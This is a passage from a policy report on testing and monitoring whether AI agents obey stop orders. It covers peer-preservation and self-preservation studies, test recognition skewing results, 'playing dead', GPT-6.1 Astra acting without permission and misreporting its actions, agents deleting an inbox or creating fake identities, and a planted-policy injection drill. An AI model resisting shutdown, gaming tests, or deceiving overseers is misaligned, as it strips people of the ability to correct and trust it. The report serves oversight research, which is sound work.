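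The director's request to shut down the other agent is the kind of task that brought the interference back, although it is reassuring that the purchasing agent normally has plenty of unrelated work. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), companies are starting to have one agent supervise another, and a supervisor that protects the agents under it would be a poor safeguard.

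Other experiments support the same conclusion. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, by researchers at two University of California campuses, reports that models acted to protect other models, without instructions to do so, at rates of up to 99%. The researchers had only told each model about its past dealings with the other, and the effect was stronger when the other had been cooperative.

A model can also become more protective of itself when another model is present. *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* tested four models on shutdown decisions with and without information about a peer. With that information, GPT-4o's rate of self-preservation rose from 1% to 43%, and Gemini 3 Flash's from 2% to 83%, though at least one of the four models complied fully. A certificate based on tests of the purchasing agent alone would therefore be weak evidence about its behaviour once the hospital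 had added the delivery agent. Homeland Security Newswire says that stand-down drills must take place while agents are working as a team.

### What 3,000 clean trials allow

Four of the models that Biyani and colleagues tested had no recorded non-compliance in 3,000 responses on SWE-chat. If a model disobeys with probability p each time, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 independent trials is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%, so the 95% limit on the true rate is about 0.1%, against 1% for the 300 clean trials discussed earlier. (A good shortcut is to divide three by the number of trials.)

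A rate of 0.1% would still mean about 1,000 disobeyed orders in every million. Even the 0.1% limit is too low, because the trials were not independent. The 3,000 responses came from 50 recordings, with 60 orders inserted into each. If a model responded the same way to all 60 orders in a recording, there would effectively be 50 trials, and the limit would be about 5.8%. If each recording was worth ten independent trials, the limit would be about 0.6%. Biyani and colleagues allow for this by treating each recording as a unit when they calculate the uncertainty in their rates. Certifiers should do the same and report the number of separate situations as well as the number of trials.

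The limit also applies only to orders like the tested ones. Fable 5 disobeyed none of its 3,000 signed orders on SWE-chat and 0.0% of those on Terminal-Bench, but it disobeyed 23% of the orders on Terminal-Bench when the researchers removed the signature check. Testing more signed orders would not have revealed this.

### How well models recognise tests

Larger samples don't help much either if the agent can recognise tests. Suppose the purchasing agent resists 2% of the stop orders it believes are real, obeys whenever it recognises a test, and recognises 90% of tests. It can fail only the other 10% of tests, so the expected failure rate is 0.1 × 2% = 0.2%. In 3,000 independent trials, the certifier would see about six failures and conclude that the true rate was probably below 0.4%. If the agent recognised every real order as real, it would resist 20,000 in a million, while the certifier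 would expect 2,000 from the test results. More trials would only make the certifier more confident in the 0.2% estimate.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well models can recognise tests. Two of them work at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models. The researchers showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five yes-or-no questions about whether a transcript came from a test. They chose the questions separately for each model, because questions that work well on one model can do little better than chance on another.

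Their main measure is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones. Developers have since released more capable models, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5, which Biyani and colleagues tested, so the best current model would probably score above 0.89.

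A more suspicious model recognises more tests but also mistakes more real conversations for tests, so a score of 0.89 does not mean that the model recognises 89% of tests. If its ratings of tests and of real conversations follow bell curves of equal width, a model with that score that recognised 90% of tests would also mistake about a third of real conversations for tests. If the purchasing agent made the same mistakes about stop orders, it would also obey the third of real orders that it mistook for tests. Its real failure rate would then be about 1.35% rather than 2%, and the measured rate of 0.2% would be too low by a factor of nearly seven. For a model with a score of 0.76, the factor would be about four.

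Li and colleagues measured how well models can recognise a test when asked, but a model at work may never consider whether it is in one. Testers can also count how often a model mentions unprompted that it may be in a test. This gives only a minimum, because a model can recognise a test without saying so. Anthropic reported that such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during the training of its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model. Models that don't write out their reasoning make such remarks less than 1% of the time, but Li and colleagues point out that this doesn't mean they are unaware.

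### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Researchers disagree about how much it matters whether a model recognises that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a study of six models with published weights, concludes that evaluation awareness can't be ignored but also can't be reduced to one number. The 2026 papers it cites include "Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety" and "Evaluation Awareness in Language Models Has Limited Effect on Behaviour". Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which changing the internal signals associated with awareness changed the models' safety-related behaviour, so recognition directly affects behaviour in at least some models.

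Recognising tests can also make an agent look worse than it is. Li and colleagues note that a model may misbehave because it realises that its actions in a simulation have no consequences, and Gemini's remarks in the Palisade experiment fit this explanation. Suppose an agent resists 5% of the orders it believes are simulated and 0.1% of those it believes are real. If it recognises 90% of tests, its measured rate of resistance is about 4.5%, but its rate after release could be as low as 0.1%. A certifier who knows only that an agent can recognise tests therefore can't tell whether the measured rate is too low or too high.

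For a regulator, wrongly passing an agent is more serious than wrongly failing one. An agent that fails because it was playing along with an unrealistic scenario may lose its vendor a few months of sales while the testers build a more realistic test, whereas one that passes because it recognised the test could be deployed in 200 hospitals. It makes sense to investigate suspiciously good results at least as carefully as bad ones, although the vendor will usually press for a second look only at the bad ones.

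### When safe behaviour carries over

*Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) examines when an agent that accepts shutdown in one setting will also accept it in a similar one. The paper defines a setting by its possible situations, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one situation to another, and the rewards. Some situations count as safe, such as those in which the agent has shut down, and the agent can't leave a safe situation once it has entered it.

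The first result is about agents that pursue a known reward almost as well as possible. Suppose every agent scoring within 4 points of the maximum in the test setting shuts down in fewer than ten steps on average. Then in a sufficiently similar setting, every agent scoring within 2 points of the maximum will shut down in fewer than eleven steps, provided it does not "play dead". Two settings are similar if the same actions earn similar rewards and lead to similar situations with similar probabilities.

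An agent plays dead if it enters a situation that closely resembles shutdown but that it can leave. For example, the purchasing agent's harness might have a "paused" status that looks the same as "stopped" on the finance director's screen but lets a scheduled reminder wake the agent. Adding this status could be a small change to the software. Gunter and colleagues show that arbitrarily small changes of this kind can turn an agent that always shuts down into one that never does.

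The second result applies to language models. A model converts its input text into a list of numbers, which it uses to calculate the probability of each possible next word fragment. A small change in those numbers can change the probabilities only by a limited amount. Gunter and colleagues use this to derive a limit on how quickly the agent's chance of shutting down can fall as its inputs become less like those in the test. In principle, a certifier could use the limit to decide how far a certificate extends beyond the tested inputs. The hospital's vendor would probably need the developer's help to calculate it.

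The guarantees stop applying in several cases that matter for the hospital:

- The developer updates the model. Both results concern an agent whose way of choosing actions is fixed, although its memory may change.
- The agent has learned a different goal from the one its developer intended. The first result requires a known reward, and Gunter and colleagues consider near-perfect agents for real-world goals extremely unlikely anyway.
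- The agent delays a stop or influences the decision to order one, but shuts down later. The definition of safety that Gunter and colleagues use permits this, whereas shutdown instructability does not.
- The agent knows for certain whether it is in a test or at work. Gunter and colleagues say that no guarantee is possible in this case.

Because of the last exception, the theory can't solve the problem of recognition. To apply the results, a vendor would first have to show that the purchasing agent can't tell the two settings apart, which is hard to do.

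The mathematical sense of similarity may also differ from the ordinary one. Qwen's rate rose thirteenfold between SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, which an official might reasonably regard as similar. Until someone can calculate how similar a test is to the place where an agent will be used, such as a hospital, regulators have to rely on testing in more settings.

### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

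In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. It had planned to release the model in October to do more complex tasks in its products with less human help. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users what it had done (Rai 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

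In some tests, GPT-6.1 Astra carried on with a project without asking for permission. It also misreported its actions more than its predecessor did. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* says that Jain reported worse results than the previous version's in two safety evaluations, and that the original report did not identify them. None of the reported faults was a refusal to stop, but they still bear on corrigibility. For example, a finance director can't correct an agent that gives her a false account of its payments.

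Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model had improved on "laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets hard. In deciding to pause the release, OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions.

The case is good evidence that a company will sometimes act on a bad test result, even if that means not launching a product. It is much weaker evidence that the tests predict behaviour, because OpenAI did not release the model and nobody can compare the results with how the model would have behaved after release. An approval agency would have the same difficulty, since it would rarely find out that it had rejected a good agent, although it could find out that it had passed a bad one.

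The comparison with the previous version makes the result more convincing because, if both versions took the same artificial tests, the artificiality alone is less likely to explain the difference. The comparison would be less reliable if the new version was better at recognising tests. If it behaved better when it recognised one, it would behave worse in actual use than the results suggest, and OpenAI's decision would be even easier to defend. The tests would exaggerate the problem if recognising them made it careless.

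OpenAI also chose the tests and decided what counted as passing. The UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did release, was more likely than two earlier models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. Outsiders can't tell how much worse GPT-6.1 had to be for OpenAI to shelve it. If a developer wrote down its limits before testing, outsiders could see whether it kept to them.

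### Getting more information from a test

Testers could make the purchasing agent's tests more realistic by building them from its own work. The vendor could run the agent for a few weeks under close supervision, record its sessions, and insert stop orders into the recordings. Outside judges who compared Biyani and colleagues' tests found those built from real developers' sessions significantly harder to recognise as tests than those built from benchmarks.

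The recordings should preferably come from the same model that the agent runs on. Li and colleagues found that transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 looked more like real use to every model that judged them, whereas those written by GPT and Gemini models looked more like tests. An agent might therefore suspect a test if it had to continue a conversation that another model had written. The vendor would have to make new recordings whenever the developer updated the model.

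Testers should also spread their trials over more situations. With 3,000 trials, they would learn more from 1,000 recordings with three orders each than from 50 recordings with 60 orders each. Some orders should be fake, some should look final, and some trials should include the hospital's other agents. Testers should count an agent as non-compliant if it refuses or silently carries on, since most of the non-compliant responses on the two benchmarks were silent. The certificate should give the rate for each setting, because an average could hide a serious problem in one of them.

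Recordings can't show whether the agent would hide an invoice to avoid being stopped, so testers need a working copy of the hospital's systems in which the agent can act for several simulated weeks. They also need a reliable way to end the test. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that the shutdown controls cover the agents under test, any agents helping with the test, and every program or task that either group has started. The agents must not be able to alter the records of this work. The paper warns that once an agent has changed another organisation's system, stopping the agent may not undo the change, so the copy should have no connection to real suppliers.

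Testers can partly correct for recognition by recording, in each trial, whether the agent realised it was being tested. In the earlier example, the purchasing agent recognised 2,700 of 3,000 tests and obeyed in all of them, but it resisted six of the 300 orders it took for real. Its resistance rate was 0.2% across all the tests but 2% among those 300, and the hospital needs the second figure. Because there were so few failures, the uncertainty range for that figure is about 0.7% to 4.3%. The calculation also depends on knowing which tests the agent recognised. Testers could ask it afterwards, as Li and colleagues do, but an agent that behaves well to pass a test might also lie about having noticed it. Evidence from the model's internal activity would help check its answers.

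Finally, the certifier should publish a prediction with each certificate, for example that the agent will resist fewer than 20 of the first 10,000 orders it receives in hospitals. If monitoring later finds 200, the regulator will know the tests were at fault and can reconsider every other certificate that relied on them.

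## What a regulator could detect after deployment

A prediction that the purchasing agent will resist fewer than 20 of its first 10,000 stop orders is useful only if someone counts how many it resists. If 200 hospitals each give one stop order a week, reaching 10,000 takes 50 weeks. The agent may change several times in that period, so a regulator would have to track those changes as well as the resisted orders.

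Methods for monitoring AI systems after deployment are immature. NIST, the US standards agency, calls such monitoring crucial for confident adoption of AI, and its AI centre held three workshops with practitioners in 2025 to identify obstacles to it. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) sets out the gaps, barriers and open questions that emerged from the workshops.

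### How an approved agent changes

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that an agent's risks depend on where it works, which tools it can reach and what it has permission to do. Its example is a vending machine that Anthropic had its Claude model run. The system did poorly at first, but it did much better in Anthropic's offices after the company improved it and added a second agent as chief executive. At the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

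The regulator reopens the hospital's approval when the vendor files a change to the model, the harness or the permissions. But the agent's behavior can also change without a filing. Suppose the agent keeps notes on its work and writes down that the finance director questions any invoice above $5,000. Six months later, the agent may be splitting orders to stay below that amount, even though the model and harness have not changed.

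The model can also change without the vendor knowing. Hadfield points out that people who reach a model over the internet can't easily tell which model handled a request. Anthropic's filters for Fable 5 sent some requests to a weaker model, so an agent could pass its tests on one model and do part of its work on another.

| Change | Who knows first | New check |
|---|---|---|
| The developer routes some requests to another model | The developer | All the tests, on that model |
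| The maker of the accounting software lets the agent create user accounts | The software maker | Whether a stop also closes accounts the agent has created |
| The hospital adds an agent to chase deliveries | The hospital | A shutdown drill with both agents |
| A supplier starts answering emails with its own agent | The supplier | Fake stop orders hidden in suppliers' messages |
| The agent's notes cover more than six months | Nobody, unless the harness keeps count | Tests that start from a copy of the notes |
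| The finance director stops doing her weekly review | The hospital | Whether staff still notice when to stop the agent |

Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", roughly a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance or the system's purpose. Changes to a system that keeps learning in use do not count if the provider specified them in advance. A provider could therefore describe an agent's memory as a planned feature and never have to reassess its effects. Providers also carry out most of these assessments themselves.

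### Incident reports

Reports from hospitals cost a regulator little and can reveal failures that no tester imagined, but they omit failures that staff don't notice or don't report. Suppose the agent resists 100 of its first 10,000 stop orders. If staff notice half of these and report a fifth of those, the regulator hears of only ten, and the certifier's prediction of fewer than 20 wrongly appears correct.

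Three laws require some reporting, and their definitions matter more than their deadlines.

| Law | What counts | Deadline | Recipient | Would a harmless refusal to stop count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control, or theft of or tampering with a model's weights, that causes death or injury; some deception of the developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's emergency services office; for the 24-hour report, an authority such as the police | Only if the model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk |
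| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Much the same as in California |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights | 15 days, with 10 for a death and 2 for infrastructure | The national market surveillance authority | No |
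| EU AI Act, most capable models | Similar harms; the Code of Practice adds serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay"; the Code sets 2 to 15 days | The EU's AI Office | No, unless the model also does something like copying itself |

California's law is in force, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's duties for the most capable models already apply, but its high-risk rules start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.

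The deception clause is the only part of the American laws that covers something close to corrigibility without requiring an injury. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this. The deception must also show a greater risk of catastrophe, which in California means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion of damage. The clause does not cover an agent that hides an invoice from the finance director, because it deceives the hospital rather than its developer, or one that openly ignores her stop order, because it deceives nobody.

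None of these laws would clearly have required a report of one real incident, in which nobody was hurt. The America First Policy Institute recounts that an agent belonging to Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence, began deleting her entire email inbox. By Yue's account, she tried many times to stop it and finally had to run to her desktop computer to shut it down.

Regulators therefore learn about many harmless failures only when a company chooses to disclose them. Anthropic disclosed some on 9 October 2026, according to Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*. Anthropic's Claude models had submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions to reach protected data. Several of the cases happened during regular use, and the company said the impact was minimal.

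Even when an incident does harm, the EU duty to report it depends on a causal link to the AI system or model. Gardhouse and colleagues note that this link can be hard to establish for an agent. If the hospital's bank sends a payment after a stop order, the model may have ignored the order, the harness may have failed to deliver it, or the bank may have carried out an earlier instruction. The developer, vendor, hospital and bank each hold part of the evidence. The provider of a high-risk system must investigate a serious incident, but the Act does not specifically require it to report its findings.

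The three laws also send reports to officials rather than to whoever the agent harmed. Australia's government wants to require AI companies to tell both the affected organisation and the Australian Signals Directorate, its cyber intelligence agency, when an agent goes rogue. ASPI's *Trump backs AI self-policing as Australia moves to mandate incident reports* (2026) reported in early October that the government hoped to introduce the legislation by the end of the year. OpenAI had just apologised in Australia for unauthorised access and for being slow to report it.

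A regulator interested in corrigibility could drop the injury requirement and count every authenticated stop order that an agent failed to obey within its time limit. At 100 failures a year for each product, 400 products would generate 40,000 reports. Hospitals could send monthly totals for ordinary failures and a full report only when the agent had concealed something or interfered with the order. California's proposed 48-hour deadline would speed up required reports but wouldn't reveal failures that nobody has to report.

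### Action logs

A log of the agent's actions can show whether it carried on after a stop order and what it was doing beforehand. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre recommends logging, auditing and monitoring agents as part of an organisation's security work, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*. An organisation can do this by routing an agent's tool requests through a gateway, which can flag a sudden burst of activity or an unusually large data transfer, according to IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*.

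Monitoring of this kind caught a problem at the UK's AI Security Institute, where agents took unauthorised actions on the open internet in 10 of the 122 runs of a cyber evaluation. One agent created fake identities to get malicious code accepted into a public software project, but a human maintainer refused it. According to Eurasia Review, the institute noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. The institute had specialists on hand, but a hospital may have nobody watching its purchasing agent on a Saturday.

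Monitoring is expensive mainly because there are so many records to review. If the agent places 400 orders a week at each of 200 hospitals, and each order leaves 25 log entries, the hospitals produce 2 million entries a week. At ten seconds per entry, reading them all would take about 140 full-time staff. An automatic filter would help, but if it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless entries, it would still raise 20,000 false alarms a week. The SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, asks companies how long they would need to build a coherent timeline if one weekend produced more evidence than they normally review in a quarter.

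Reviewers could read only the entries around stop orders. With 60 entries for each of the week's 200 orders, one person could do this in about 33 hours. They would find most open refusals but miss the hidden invoice, because hiding it prevents anyone from giving the stop order. The regulator could find it only by comparing what the agent told the finance director with the bank's and suppliers' own records. Software can do much of the matching if the suppliers agree to share their records.

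The logs must also be out of the agent's reach, given the faked entries that investigators found after the Hugging Face attack. They must be kept until a regulator can inspect them. The EU AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, so an inspector who came once a year could find that the first half of the record had been deleted.

Privacy is a reason for the regulator not to collect full logs. The purchasing agent's log contains staff emails and confidential prices, and once the hospital connects the agent to the pharmacy's system, it may also contain patients' prescriptions. Gardhouse and colleagues are concerned that agents carry personal data between settings where people have different expectations about its use, and a central archive of logs would do the same. The regulator could instead collect only the time and type of each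 action and the response to each stop order, and leave the full text with the hospital until there was a reason to read it. That would protect patients fairly well, but much of the evidence of concealment is in the text.

### Registration and identification

A supplier that receives an order from an AI agent may not know whose agent it is. Hadfield compares agents to companies, which must register a name and an address where people can serve legal papers. She wants agents to have public, lasting and traceable identification, so that anyone with a complaint can find the person or business responsible.

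Registration shows who is responsible for an agent but not whether it obeys. Its main use in checking corrigibility is to link a failure in one agent to others that may share it. If an agent at one hospital hides an invoice, the regulator could use a register of each agent's model and harness to decide which of the other 399 products on the same model to retest. The register would have to be up to date, and every business that deals with agents would bear the cost of checking it.

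Some of the groundwork has begun. *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command* (Tsipursky) reports that NIST published design tenets on 27 October 2026 that support giving agents their own identities and controlling what they may do. The Stop Rogue AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress on 15 September, would have NIST develop standards for controlling agents. One supporter, the Democratic congressman Josh Gottheimer, complained that "nobody can see them or verify who built them" (ITPro, *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, 2026).

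An agent can avoid identification by using a person's account. If a hospital's head of purchasing gives an agent her password, the bank sees her name on every payment the agent makes. A specialist quoted by IT Brew recommends giving each agent an identity separate from that of the person who started it, with permissions for its particular task. The hospital could then tell the agent's payments from hers and revoke the agent's access without locking her out.

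### Stand-down drills

Homeland Security Newswire proposes the stand-down drill as a condition of access, so that organisations, especially in national security and critical infrastructure, give agents no access to their systems until they are sure the agents will obey an order to stop. A regulator could also repeat the drill without notice after deployment to monitor the agents.

Tsipursky describes a similar drill for broadband companies. At the hospital it might work like this:

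1. An authorised member of staff gives the agent several harmless jobs, including an email to a supplier and a payment that waits in a queue.
2. Halfway through, she withdraws its permission to continue.
3. Someone else checks that the queued jobs did not run, the agent's passwords no longer work, any tasks it had delegated have ended, and the log recorded all of this.

The third step is important because a screen can show that the agent has stopped while connected systems carry on, as Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch* warns. Tsipursky adds a second test, in which a document contains an instruction presented as a new company policy. The agent should treat the instruction as information and not obey it.

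The drill has to include all the agents that work together. Homeland Security Newswire draws this lesson from the Hugging Face attack, since testing each agent alone would have missed what they could do together. The hospital should stop the purchasing agent while the delivery agent is running, and check whether the delivery agent places the cancelled orders itself or restarts the purchasing agent. The hospital should then stop both. Five agents can form 26 groups of two or more, so it makes sense to start with the groups the hospital uses.

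In a hypothetical military example from Eurasia Review, an operator tells a logistics system to stop redirecting shipments. The main screen confirms the order, but a delegated agent keeps making changes through another service. By the article's definition, control has failed if people can't stop unauthorised actions in the time available, whether or not the system meant to defy them. This definition suits an inspector, who can measure when the last action happened but can't easily measure intent.

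Unannounced drills partly address the problem of agents recognising tests. If the stop order comes from the usual person during real work, the agent has little to distinguish it from any other order. A monthly drill at each hospital would give the regulator 600 results every three months. If the agent's rate of resistance had risen from 0.1% to 1%, the regulator would expect about six failures in that time instead of fewer than one. At two hours of staff time each, the drills would take 4,800 hours a year. They would also have to avoid times when a halt could leave a ward short of saline.

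Frequent drills may also teach the agent that stops are brief. In the experiments on groups of agents, interference fell considerably when shutdown seemed routine. An agent that remembers 12 harmless drills may therefore still resist an order that looks final, so some drills should look final too. Like any test that begins with a stop order, a drill cannot detect concealment.

### Periodic retesting

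Retesting covers what would be too dangerous or disruptive to try on a live ward. The vendor copies the current agent, including its notes, into a simulated hospital and repeats the tests for concealment and resistance. If the testers also send the model the same requests each time, a sudden change in its answers may reveal an unannounced update.

The main weakness of periodic retesting is delay. If the regulator retests every three months and a harmful change can happen on any day, the next test comes about six and a half weeks after the change on average. The 200 hospitals would give about 1,300 stop orders in that time. Evaluators embedded at the developer could shorten the delay by learning of an update before customers receive it.

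Small retests also miss small changes. If the rate of resistance rises from 0.1% to 0.5%, a test of 300 independent trials has a 22% chance of showing no resistance. The agent may recognise the tests more easily as they get older and descriptions of them spread, so the testers should keep some tests secret and replace others. The drills give more trials of ordinary stop orders in more realistic conditions, so the retests are best kept for detecting concealment, which the drills can't show.

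### The EU's reliance on information filed before release

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the EU AI Act relies largely on reports that companies make before a product reaches the market. The developer of a very capable model notifies the AI Office when it expects the model to cross the threshold for extra duties. It files a safety framework, then a report on that model by release. The provider of a high-risk system registers it and declares that it conforms to the rules. This information can be accurate when the company files it but not cover what the agent later does with new tools. Companies must update their documents, but periodic reports can generally satisfy that duty.

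This also weakens other parts of the law. Companies' tests of their models are supposed to match the "state of the art", a standard regulators can hardly enforce without current information about what agents can do. Gardhouse and colleagues would rather have regulators keep track of how agents behave in practice, and suggest starting by pooling the information already collected under the Act.

The Act covers more after release than this criticism may suggest. Providers of high-risk systems must collect and analyse data on how those systems perform in use, and the Code of Practice applies throughout a model's life. As Gardhouse and colleagues themselves set out, authorities can inspect premises without warning, demand documents and datasets, evaluate systems and, under some conditions, see source code. They can also use complaints and protected reports from whistleblowers to decide where to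 look. A defender of the Act could fairly say that the authorities have the powers they need and should use them.

Powers to investigate are little use to a regulator without a reason to investigate, though, and the agent that hides its failures gives it none. The organisation using a high-risk system has to monitor it, but only according to the provider's instructions, which may not mention stop orders. Makers of the tools that agents use mostly fall outside the Act's categories. The purchasing agent may not count as high-risk, in which case neither the vendor nor the hospital would have these monitoring duties. The criticism is therefore strongest for ordinary business agents, although the same exemption means the vendor would not have to file much before release either.

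### Open models and private machines

Every method described so far depends on someone who can see the agent and will cooperate with the regulator. Suppose the hospital downloads a model whose weights are public and runs it on its own server. The developer sees none of its requests and cannot suspend it, so an emergency shutdown order to the developer would not stop it. The regulator could still require the hospital to keep logs and run drills, but it would first have to know that the agent existed.

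Hadfield leaves open whether businesses should have to check a model's registration when they download it for internal use. She says this depends on the risks and notes that open models have been considerably smaller than the most advanced ones. She also accepts that smaller models may become capable enough to need regulation, and a register would then miss some important agents.

Agents on personal computers are even harder to detect. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI now runs on phones, laptops and networks, and that "you'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down." Searching people's computers for agents would seriously invade their privacy, and would mostly find agents doing routine tasks such as sorting email.

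A regulator could look instead at where private agents interact with other people's systems. A bank could refuse automated payments from an unidentified agent, and a cloud company could report an agent that was trying to break into its customers' accounts. This would catch some agents that harm outsiders and would intrude much less on privacy. It would not catch an agent that ignored its owner on her own machine, as in the case of Yue's inbox, which the public knows about because she told the story.

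## What drug, aircraft, nuclear and trading regulation show

Officials have long had to judge products that their makers understand far better than any inspector does. Medicines, airliners, reactors and trading software have all failed badly after passing some official check, and governments often changed the rules afterwards. This history is a good guide to how a check on corrigibility might go wrong, although none of these products was disposed to resist correction.

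### Medicines and medical devices

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States first tests it on animals and then, in stages, on people. As Carpenter and Ezell describe, Phase I trials test for basic toxicity in people without the disease, and Phase II and III trials test safety and efficacy in people who have it. The FDA then decides whether the company may sell the drug. After approval, it can require more trials or a new label, monitor side effects, or take the drug off the market.

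Under a 1906 law, federal officials could inspect medicines on sale and remove bad ones, but they couldn't yet keep most new ones off the market. In 1937 a company dissolved an antibacterial drug in a poisonous solvent and sold it as a syrup, killing more than 100 people. No law required the company to test the syrup for safety. Officials could seize the bottles only because the label said "elixir", which implied that the syrup contained alcohol. The Commerce Department was in a similar position in June 2026, when it used export law to restrict Anthropic's models. A government without a suitable power may still act in an emergency, but on grounds that have little to do with the danger.

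In 1938, Congress began requiring a safety review before a drug could be sold. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly outside the United States, Congress also required proof that a drug works.

Approval before sale is potentially the strongest point at which to regulate, according to the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), because a company can't earn anything from a drug until it has satisfied the FDA. The agency has much less power once the drug is on sale. Merck, for example, sold the painkiller Vioxx for five years before withdrawing it in 2004, when a trial found that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Congress responded in 2007 by letting the FDA compel companies to run studies after approval. Even so, makers of the drugs approved in 2008 were slow to finish the studies they had promised.

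Drug approval also shows the risk of relying on a substitute measure. Carpenter and Ezell note that in some fields the FDA now approves most or all new drugs on "surrogate endpoints", such as tumour growth, because waiting to see whether patients live longer would take too long. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, expecting this to save lives, until a trial found that patients on two of the drugs died more often than those on a placebo. A shutdown test is also a surrogate, because it measures whether the purchasing agent halts during a dummy payment, while the regulator wants to know whether people could correct the agent when it matters. Only comparing test results with the agent's later behaviour can show whether the test predicts that behaviour.

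The AI Now Institute considers the information the FDA produces as important as the safety of each product. The FDA publishes much of what companies submit, so doctors can decline to prescribe a drug, and insurers can decline to pay for it, even if the FDA has approved it too readily. The hospital's insurer could likewise refuse to cover losses from any agent whose vendor won't publish its results on stop orders.

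The FDA depends on the companies it regulates for money as well as evidence. Company fees fund 65% of the FDA's work, according to a 2022 estimate cited by the AI Now Institute. The agency negotiates the fees with the industry every five years and reports back on whether it met its deadlines.

Regulators of medical devices that contain AI have to decide how to handle updates. Since the end of 2022, US law has let a device's maker agree planned changes with the FDA in advance. The maker submits a plan that describes each change, its risks and how it will be tested. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make the changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. A company whose software looks for tumours in scans might get approval to retrain it on new images, provided the software still finds at least 95% of the tumours in a fixed set of test scans.

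A regulator of agents could use such plans to shorten the queue of 400 approvals that one model update might reopen. Each vendor would agree the tests and pass marks with the regulator beforehand, run the tests on the updated model, file the results and switch to the new model. Such plans suit a tumour detector because it does one task and each test scan has a known right answer. A new general-purpose model, however, may have abilities that nobody planned for, including a better ability to recognise the agreed tests. I would let the plan cover changes that the vendor designs itself, and treat a new model as a new product.

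The comparison with drugs also fails because one patient's bad reaction doesn't cause another's, whereas 200 agents running on the same model can all start to fail on the day of an update. Releasing each update to ten hospitals first would give the other 190 some protection. The AI Now Institute thinks the FDA's approach transfers best to finished applications, which is a reason to approve the purchasing agent as the hospital uses it rather than the model alone.

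### Aircraft and the Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies an aircraft's design before airlines may carry passengers in it. It authorises the manufacturer's own employees to do much of the checking and to confirm on its behalf that a design meets the rules. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes how this arrangement failed. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, but much of its evidence comes from Boeing's own records.

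Boeing was in a hurry to compete with a new Airbus. The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and these made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing therefore added software called MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down. MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two angle sensors. Boeing expected pilots to cope if MCAS malfunctioned, though most of them didn't know it existed.

The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017 without some important information:

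- Boeing planned in 2013 to describe MCAS as part of an existing function, which would avoid stricter certification and more pilot training. An employee authorised to act for the FAA agreed to this.
- In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing kept the result to itself, and no rule required it to do otherwise.
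- In 2016 an authorised employee raised concerns inside Boeing about faulty sensor data and about MCAS activating repeatedly. He did not pass them on to the FAA, and Boeing did not change the design enough to deal with them.

On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot riding in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to use two switches that cut the power to the tail control. They landed safely, but the captain's maintenance entry didn't mention the switches, so the next day's crew didn't know they had worked. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019 the same kind of fault brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight, killing 157. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the EU and Canada had acted.

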